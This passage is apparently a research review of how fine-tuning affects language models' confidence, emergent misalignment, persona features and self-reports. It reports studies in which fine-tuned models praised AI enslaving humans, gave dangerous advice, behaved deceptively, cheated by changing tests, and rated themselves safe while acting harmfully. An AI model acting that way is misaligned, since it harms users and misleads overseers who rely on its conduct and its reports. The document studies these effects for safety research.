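*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also looks at ranking, checking whether confidence stops ranking pairs of answers correctly during further fine-tuning. It reports that calibration can change significantly after supervised fine-tuning, because changes in confidence don't always match changes in answer quality.

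### More confident in its own answers

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only been pretrained, into an assistant by fine-tuning it broadly on instructions and preferred replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this instruction tuning. On MMLU, the tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Since the models became more accurate, forgetting cannot explain their poorer calibration.

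The chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, added another 2.7 points to the ECE. With both changes, the ECE rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 points in Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message with the question, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options on every question, so the answer attributed to the model was often one it would not have chosen.

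The models were more confident when the answer appeared as the assistant's:

| Measure of confidence | Average gap, six open models | Gap, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The gap also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options. It varied widely between models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, the gap was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B.

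Only one of four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were presented as the assistant's, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. When they were presented as the user's, it was between about 135% and 243%. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

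A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in the assistant's message as one they had reason to give. The answer and the stored facts are the same in both conditions, so something other than knowledge of the fact must affect confidence. This is evidence for the kind of general influence that the trait account describes.

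The assistant's role may not explain the gap. The stated-percentage prompts also differed in wording: one condition asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The model may also tend to endorse any text it seems to have produced, whatever character it is playing. Researchers could test this by keeping the wording the same and giving the assistant a different character. The experiment also doesn't show that instruction tuning created the gap, because base models have no built-in assistant role for comparison.

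### Confidence in character

Telling a model that it has a certain personality can change its stated confidence without any training. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to rate how relevant documents were to search queries and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Before each task, a prompt described the model as high or low in one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness (being careful and responsible) or neuroticism (being prone to worry). The researchers compared the ten resulting characters with the same model given no description.

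The models' confidence changed with the character description. Highly neurotic characters were less confident whether they were right or wrong. Highly conscientious characters were suitably confident when right but remained too confident when wrong. Characters low in conscientiousness had the best overall balance between overconfidence and underconfidence. The descriptions also changed the relevance ratings, so the differences in calibration don't come only from changes in confidence.

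These results show that a model's stated confidence depends partly on how it presents itself. A model told that it is anxious can imitate the way anxious people talk, and psychologists have already linked neuroticism with low confidence. The weights do not change, and the effect depends on the description being in the prompt.

Prompting is weaker evidence than fine-tuning about what training does, because it shows that a model can express different levels of confidence, but not that training on a few facts would select one of them. A list of stationmasters doesn't describe a character, so the model would have to infer one from the way the answers are written. To test this, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same facts, one with confident answers and one with hesitant answers, then measure both kinds of confidence on other subjects without a personality prompt.

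## How does emergent misalignment spread, and does guessing spread in the same way?

Emergent misalignment spreads to subjects far from the training examples, but is usually strongest on prompts that resemble those examples. Guessing also spreads beyond the training subject, and a few experiments connect the two effects. Researchers have measured the spread of guessing in much less detail, so it is unclear whether guessing follows the same pattern.

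### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on 6,000 requests for code. Every answer contained a security flaw, and none warned the user about it. The models then wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time on questions unrelated to code, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*.

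The rate varies a good deal between experiments and between questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. These are some of the alignment scores by question, where higher is better:

| Subject of the question | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|
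| What the model would wish for | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| What it would do as ruler of the world | 66.8% | 96.7% |
| Gender roles | 87.9% | 98.3% |
| Making money quickly | 83.7% | 92.5% |
| Feeling bored | 94.9% | 97.4% |

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users giving a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become misaligned, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever is giving them, because someone who writes flawed code to help a teacher is not malicious.

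A similar control could test whether guessing spreads in the same way. Researchers could fine-tune one model on made-up names of stationmasters, presented as fact, and another on the same names given in reply to requests for characters in a novel. If only the first model began to guess about drug doses, the cause would be what the answers imply about the speaker, not the new names.

### Features for malicious characters

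Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Wrong answers in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank.

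Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features became more active on 44 test questions after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the original GPT-4o with 1,000 of these features, one at a time, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

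The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

These features suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning can make all 6,000 bad answers more probable by strengthening one character who would give them. That character would also give bad answers to unrelated questions, such as those about boredom or world government.

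False statements and malice are partly separate even in emergent misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did. Models trained on insecure code were also less likely to give incorrect answers than models trained on bad advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They fine-tuned each one on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' replies to eight open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers. The researchers also steered the models trained on good answers:

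| Model | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning | Highest rate from steering one feature | Label of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | Harmful jailbreak persona |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | Prescriptive gender morality |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% | Propagandistic praise |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% | Machiavellian strategist |

Even among the 126 features that Vetter and colleagues selected as promising, only about a fifth caused misalignment while leaving the replies coherent. Randomly chosen features almost never did. The features' labels also suggest several kinds of bad behaviour rather than a single evil character.

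Steering could also nearly remove the effect. Subtracting one feature from Gemma 2 cut its misalignment rate to about 1% after training in any of the three subjects. Another method was to strengthen features that harmful training had weakened. In the Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening one such feature, labeled "polite uncertainty markers", reduced the rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

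Harmful advice had therefore weakened a feature that apparently relates to expressing uncertainty, and restoring the feature also restored good behaviour. This is one of the more direct signs that misalignment and guessing might share a mechanism. However, the feature's link to uncertainty is based on an automatically generated description, and Vetter and colleagues did not test whether the feature affects how often the model abstains.

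### A character made of harmless facts

Fine-tuning can change the character a model plays even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts about Hitler's life, such as his taste in music. No single fact identified him, but the model began to answer as Hitler and express matching views on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it answered other questions as if it were the 19th century.

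In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced the first of these effects without any training. They put harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, then asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents and year of birth. With about six facts in the prompt, it answered as Hitler half the time. With about ten, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

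The researchers explain the sudden change by treating each fact as evidence about which character is speaking. If *p* is the probability that the model adopts the character, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = starting value + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −6 and each fact in the prompt adds 1. Three facts bring the total to −3, which gives a probability of about 5%. Six facts bring it to 0, or 50%, and nine bring it to 3, or about 95%. Each fact adds the same amount of evidence, but most of the change in behaviour happens between the third fact and the ninth.

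Fine-tuning and prompting should then be able to cancel each other out. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts and put answers typical of an AI assistant into the prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

The prompts did not work for every kind of fact. Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names caused essentially no change of character. Berczi and colleagues suggest that facts change the model's character only if they fit one it already knows from pretraining.

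This makes it harder to explain guessing in the same way. A list of stationmasters or company addresses doesn't describe a character. If fine-tuning on such a list selects one, it must do so through the form of the answers, for instance by suggesting someone who always has a short, definite reply. The bird names show that a model can pick up this general sort of pattern from fine-tuning even when it doesn't from a prompt.

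### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Steering shows that a general change is possible, but not how much of a trained behaviour will appear in another subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that a simple formula often predicts that amount. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour with a brief description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with users too readily).

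They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, varying the learning rate and other settings so that some versions learned the behaviour more strongly than others. They then measured how often each version gave unsafe advice in its training subject (the in-domain rate) and in other subjects, such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs (the out-of-domain rate).

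The two rates fall roughly on a straight line after a probit transform. This is the same function, Φ⁻¹, that Park and colleagues used to score how well a model knows what it knows. It converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The formula is

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate).

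The intercept *α* sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%, and the slope *β* sets how quickly the out-of-domain rate rises with the in-domain rate. Each pair of subjects has its own line, and models from different companies fall on roughly the same line for a given pair. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line accounts for 97% of the variation (*R*² = 0.97).

The slope depends on which layers the researchers train. For this pair of subjects, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The predictions below use those slopes with an invented intercept of −0.5 for both:

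| Unsafe medical advice | After the transform | Predicted unsafe repair advice, first three layers | Predicted unsafe repair advice, last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 2 | 78% | 59% |

In the second row, for example, the first-layer prediction is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, and 55% of the area under the curve is to the left of 0.13. The choice of layers doesn't affect the result in the first row, but it makes a large difference in the last.

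The real models behaved in much the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of versions whose rates of unsafe answers in the training subject were within 2 percentage points of each other. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other subjects by a median of only 2 points overall, but by a median of 28 points where both versions gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training subject.

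Common ways of restraining fine-tuning had little effect on the slope. In Qwen 2.5 14B, neither LoRA nor weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, changed it by more than 0.13. Models with stronger restraints gave less unsafe advice elsewhere mainly because they had learned less of the behaviour.

Sycophancy spread even more completely, with rates in other subjects close to the rate in the training subject whichever layers the researchers trained. Behaviours that seem equally general can therefore spread to different extents, and guessing could spread like either of these two behaviours or like neither.

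The formula is only a rough guide for a new model. Fitting the line to four of the five models and using it to predict the fifth model's results gave a typical error of about 10 percentage points. For one pair of subjects, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

A straight line also doesn't show that a persona is responsible, because earlier research found similar lines for the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Mukherjee and colleagues found them for Qwen's scores in reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage given with the question. Those scores also carried over less when the researchers trained later layers.

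"Unsafe" is a broad category here too. In a large sample of medical and repair advice, 25.4% of the replies were unsafe by the researchers' own criteria, but only 4.3% were misaligned by the stricter criteria of the original work on emergent misalignment. The line mostly describes the spread of bad advice, much of it not openly hostile.

### Does similarity explain the spread without a persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a change of persona is the wrong explanation. On their view, misalignment spreads to prompts that the model already represented in a similar way to the training prompts. They tested this by running the original model on both sets of prompts before any fine-tuning and calculating

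distance = 1 − cosine(test prompt, average training prompt).

The study used 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts tended to draw less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with only −0.07 in the original models. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

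This looks like what Kaplan and colleagues found for forgotten facts, where new names did the most damage to similar old ones. It also conflicts with the simplest version of the trait account, in which resemblance to the training data matters little. If emergent misalignment, the best-known example of a general change, depends on similarity, finding that guessing fades as questions become less like the training data would not rule out a general habit of guessing.

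The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

They also questioned whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction from training on bad medical advice was similar to the one from bad financial advice (average cosine 0.77) but almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

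Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning switched on an evil persona, the two should behave alike. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The average for the evil prompt combines very different results, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, which had a correlation of −0.65. The main correlations may also overstate how predictable individual prompts are, because they were calculated from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that worked best.

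Other work also supports a general link between similarity and the spread of misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores after fine-tuning, and accounted for 20–50% of the variation. Fine-tuning also tended to shift the activations for test prompts in the same direction as those for training prompts, especially when the two sets of activations already overlapped.

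Vetter and colleagues do not discuss Li and colleagues' objection, but their steering results answer part of it. A prompt's similarity to the training data predicts whether it will draw a harmful answer, but doesn't explain why adding a single feature, without any fine-tuning, can cause misalignment on a range of questions. The two explanations are compatible if training strengthens features for malicious characters most on prompts like those in the training data.

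Some of Vetter and colleagues' other results support Li and colleagues' view. The feature that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 or Qwen often could not be used to remove misalignment from a model that fine-tuning had misaligned. The misalignment evidently had different internal causes in different models, as it would if it depended on the training data.

A third explanation is that fine-tuning weakens what developers taught the model last. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model loses trained restraints and reverts towards a plain text predictor. This could explain a link between misalignment and guessing more simply than a shared persona would, because developers also teach abstention after pretraining. Hostile answers and invented facts might then appear together just because both kinds of restraint had weakened.

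Evidence on this explanation is mixed. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing the habit of refusing can't be the whole cause. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more.

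### Truthfulness carries over between subjects

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the idea of a persona to truthfulness, which is closer to a model's knowledge of its limits. The paper suggests that a model learns during pretraining that some writers are generally reliable. A news agency and a medical journal write about different things, but they share features such as a formal style. By grouping such writers together, the model could carry truthfulness from one subject to another.

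They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. One version learned the true answers and another learned the false ones. The researchers tested both on 164 TruthfulQA questions about other facts, and on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions:

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful on the separate set (human judges) |
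|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO, another question set | 37.8% | 49.2% |

The training questions contained no information about the test questions, so the changes on TruthfulQA suggest a general tendency. Truthfulness also improved in categories left out of training, such as health, law and economics. Training on about 160 questions, a fifth of the data, worked as well as training on four times as many, and the trait account predicts all of these results.

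The results outside TruthfulQA are weaker. The 5-point gain on the separate set is within the margin of error, although the drop after training on false answers is too large to be chance. Joshi and colleagues also point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that the right answer is often "no". A model could improve on such questions by learning to contradict them.

Training on TriviaQA lowered truthfulness by nearly 15 points, which is surprising because its answers are true. Those answers are usually a name or a short phrase, so the model may have learned to give a definite reply without challenging the question. If so, this would resemble the loss of abstention in models trained on short answers.

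Joshi and colleagues also tested where a truthful persona comes from by training a model on arithmetic written by imaginary authors, who used each symbol either correctly or incorrectly. In one version, some authors were right about nearly every symbol and others were wrong about nearly every one. The model predicted that a reliable new author would be right about a symbol that this author had never used in training. In the other, each author was right about a different mixture of symbols, and the model did not consistently predict this. The model could generalise truthfulness only if truthful authors formed a recognisable group.

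The same condition might apply to admitting ignorance. A model could learn a general habit of caution from pretraining if writers who say "I don't know" about one subject also tend to say it about others. Joshi and colleagues did not test this. They studied only falsehoods that appear in the training text, such as popular myths, and deliberately excluded those a model makes up with no basis in that text, such as an invented stationmaster.

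### Has anyone measured guessing in misaligned models?

The closest measurements are in OpenAI's research on persona features. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming tasks that showed cheating, such as changing the tests meant to check the code. This model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more willing to answer questions about events after its training data ended and to state answers confidently when it lacked the tool needed to find them.

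Both are forms of guessing, and they appeared without open hostility. An o3-mini model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning answered more questions that required tools it didn't have, but not more questions about later events. The increase in guessing may therefore depend on the model or the kind of training.

Steering provides more direct evidence that guessing is linked to misalignment. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer more questions about events it could not know about. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat than in a comparison model, though less active than in openly misaligned models. A partial shift towards this persona might be enough to cause guessing but not malice.

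However, the researchers chose the steering strength based on its effect, and Che and Li's results showed that strong steering can exaggerate a feature's role in ordinary behaviour. Questions about recent events may also be a special case, since they were the only ones Kazei's model refused.

Researchers also treat making things up as a persona in its own right. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the usual method. One prompt encourages the model to hallucinate and another simply asks it to be helpful. The direction, or "persona vector", is the difference between the average activations:

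*v* = average over made-up answers − average over other answers.

Adding *v* to the activations should bring out the behaviour, but the method doesn't show that narrow fine-tuning would move a model along *v*. It also starts from a model told to make things up, so *v* could represent playing a part more than failing to notice that it doesn't know something. Li and colleagues note that the original research on persona vectors found broad shifts in persona after narrow fine-tuning. Tracking *v* alongside a direction for malice could show whether a model moves along both together.

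A fuller test would fine-tune a model on insecure code or bad advice and count how often it abstains on obscure questions, some close to the training data and some far from it. None of the published measurements above does this. No one appears to have fitted the probit line to guessing either, since Mukherjee and colleagues studied only unsafe advice and sycophancy.

Fitting it would be straightforward in principle. Researchers would train many versions of a model on unknown facts in one subject, then measure how often each version answered unanswerable questions in that subject and in others. They would need to start with models that abstain fairly often, as Gemma did in Ellinger and Groh's experiment, because training could hardly lower the abstention rate of a model that rarely abstains.

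### Comparing the two effects

The comparison below concerns the loss of abstention, not the forgetting of known facts.

| | Emergent misalignment | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Usually 2,000 to 6,000 bad answers; 90 harmless facts can change the character | 400 questions and answers, or 90 news articles; the minimum is unknown |
| Reach | Many subjects, but unevenly | New kinds of question and made-up subjects; few tests of distant ones |
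| Dependence on similarity | Strong for harmful answers, slight for sycophancy | Unclear; no one has measured it against distance |
| Internal direction | Single features can cause or nearly remove it, but directions can differ between training sets | Steering can change refusals, but the published recognition features explain little of ordinary abstention |
| Effect of regularisation | LoRA and weight decay barely change the slope; training only late layers lowers it for unsafe advice | LoRA gives little protection; freezing most weights at random preserves much abstention |
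| Reversal | About 120 good answers, even on another subject | A few further training steps can help, but caution may spread to questions the model can answer |

The entries on regularisation are hard to compare. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much a behaviour spread for a given amount of learning in the training subject. Shen and colleagues measured only how much abstention survived, so freezing weights may have reduced guessing everywhere without changing how it spreads.

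Guessing seems to spread from more ordinary training data than emergent misalignment does. Emergent misalignment generally follows training on bad answers, and good answers in the same subject seldom cause much of it. Abstention collapsed in Gemma after training mostly on answers that it already gave, and in Llama 3.1 8B after training on news articles. By contrast, when Vetter and colleagues trained models on web documents that strongly activated the malicious features, the models often became incoherent but rarely misaligned. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents caused misalignment in up to 10.8% of replies.

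The two effects also differ in how easily training can reverse them. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which cut its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, cut the rate to 0.5%. Some behaviours in a wider test did not return fully to normal. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the general hostility was easier to remove than the habit of writing insecure code that had caused it.

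Restoring abstention is harder than removing hostility. An assistant never needs to give a hostile answer, so a general shift away from hostility is enough. But it should decline only some questions, and a general shift towards caution doesn't help it distinguish those from the ones it can answer. This is why An and Xu's model, after learning to abstain on one set of questions, refused many others that it could have answered.

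## Can a fine-tuned model tell how it has changed?

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a large change in their behaviour, even if nobody trained them to. But some models that give harmful answers describe themselves as safe, and ordinary models seem to be poor at describing how they differ from one another. There is much less evidence on whether a model can report that it has started to guess more or can no longer recall facts it once could.

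### Naming a behaviour without being taught to

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models about that behaviour directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that had learned to take risks described itself as "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chose between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on insecure code could describe the code it wrote as insecure.

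Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, and another learned to write code with security flaws. Others learned a game in which the model gets the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The researchers then asked each model about its behaviour, for instance whether it preferred risk or safety. The table shows how often the answers matched the training:

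| Trained behaviour | LoRA in all layers | Smallest possible LoRA, in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% |

The questions included a good deal of help. One stated that the model had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. Bozoukov and colleagues also don't report how the models answered before fine-tuning, so some of the fine-tuned models' answers may not have come from the training.

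Adding one constant vector to a model's activations reproduced nearly all of these self-descriptions, so the model may produce them without observing itself. A vector that pushes a model towards risk could make it both choose the risky lottery and reply "risk" when asked what it prefers.

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and each produced the right self-description for the other behaviour only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each domain. But the vectors would differ even if the original model had one general ability to report whatever fine-tuning adds, because risk and insecure code are different things to report.

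*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another experiment, whose result is harder to explain by a simple push. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for how much each attribute of an option should count. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Random weights don't match any familiar character, so the models couldn't have worked them out from a stereotype.

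### Models that rate themselves as harmful

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's descriptions of itself change with its behavior as that behavior gets worse and then better. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then realigned the models with correct answers to the same questions, or with secure code.

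To measure conduct, they gave each model 320 prompts designed to draw out abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and scored the most harmful of ten replies to each. To measure self-assessment, they asked the models to choose between labels such as "harmless" and "harmful", to rate themselves in words and in numbers, and to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a label. They also asked what the models would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. The scores below are averages over the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

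| Measure | Wrong trivia | Wrong trivia, then realigned | Insecure code | Insecure code, then realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to 0 on all three measures. Across all 15 models (three original, six misaligned and six realigned), the rank correlation between conduct and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79. None of the prompts showed the models examples of their own behaviour.

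However, the models' self-ratings improved more than their behavior did. Realigning the trivia models cut their self-rated harmfulness by over three-quarters but their measured harmfulness by only about two-fifths. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought these models were safer than they were. The self-ratings also depended on the form of the question. Trivia models rated themselves most harmful when they chose between two labels and least harmful when they gave a number.

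Vaugrante and colleagues accept that these models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful without introspection. If fine-tuning makes a model play a malicious character, that character would give harmful advice and also call itself harmful. The self-ratings would still be useful for monitoring, but only if the character always described itself honestly.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

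Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found models that did not recognize how they had changed. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one cautious and one that endorsed harmful views, and asked which it resembled more. They again measured each model's conduct by the most harmful of its ten replies to each prompt.

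| Training data | Prompts that drew a harmful reply | Chose the harmful system's description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own replies. The model trained on financial advice labeled 99% of its harmful replies as its own. The one trained on insecure code labeled 97% of its harmless replies as its own, but only 14% of its harmful ones. The split was smaller with Llama 3.1 70B.

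The models that chose the safe description had partly detected the change. They rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A model that rates itself below the midpoint could easily choose "safe" when given only two descriptions. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had given themselves a similar average rating of 0.36, so the two studies' results differ less than the forced choice suggests.

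A model's self-description and behaviour can also change separately. Weckauff and colleagues first trained a model on 600 examples in which an assistant claimed to be conscious, then on harmful advice. This model rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the harmful advice, but behaved about the same. In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment.

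It is unclear why the kind of training data matters so much. Li and colleagues found that bad medical advice and insecure code changed Olmo along nearly unrelated directions. This hints that different harmful data may produce different characters, only some of which think of themselves as harmful.

### Does a model know anything about itself in particular?

A model that says it rarely gives in to pressure might be right only because AI assistants in general rarely do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set out to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of AI assistants in general. They tested twelve models, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating for points and discriminating between people.

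The models had to predict how their behaviour would vary across the many conditions in each evaluation. In the sycophancy test, for example, the conditions are academic subjects. The model answers an exam question correctly, the user insists that another answer is right, and the test measures how often the model abandons its correct answer in each subject. If a model gives in often on law and rarely on chemistry, and predicts this, its predictions will correlate strongly with its behaviour.

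The researchers asked each model about itself, then asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. As another control, they averaged what the other models said about themselves and used that to predict the first model's behaviour. The table shows the average correlations:

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
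|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The first column has the lowest numbers, but it should have the highest if models had private knowledge of their own tendencies. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the question about AI in general worked about as well or better. Seeing the test items helped models predict how an AI would behave, but not how they themselves would differ from other AIs.

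The last column has an advantage because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise. A fairer comparison used each model's answers separately. They had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. When they had only a description of the situation, their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Some models said they would never behave harmfully. A constant answer can't predict variation, so it counts as a correlation of zero, which partly explains the figure of 0.04.

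Giving models records of their past behaviour didn't reveal any private knowledge either. Models given their own measured rates on other conditions reached a correlation of 0.19, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records.

### Why the test of capability reveals so little

One of the nine evaluations was about knowledge. It measured accuracy in 57 academic subjects, with 20 questions in each. The models agreed closely on which subjects were hard, which left little about any one model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation that is specific to a model as

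1 − (*r* / *c*)².

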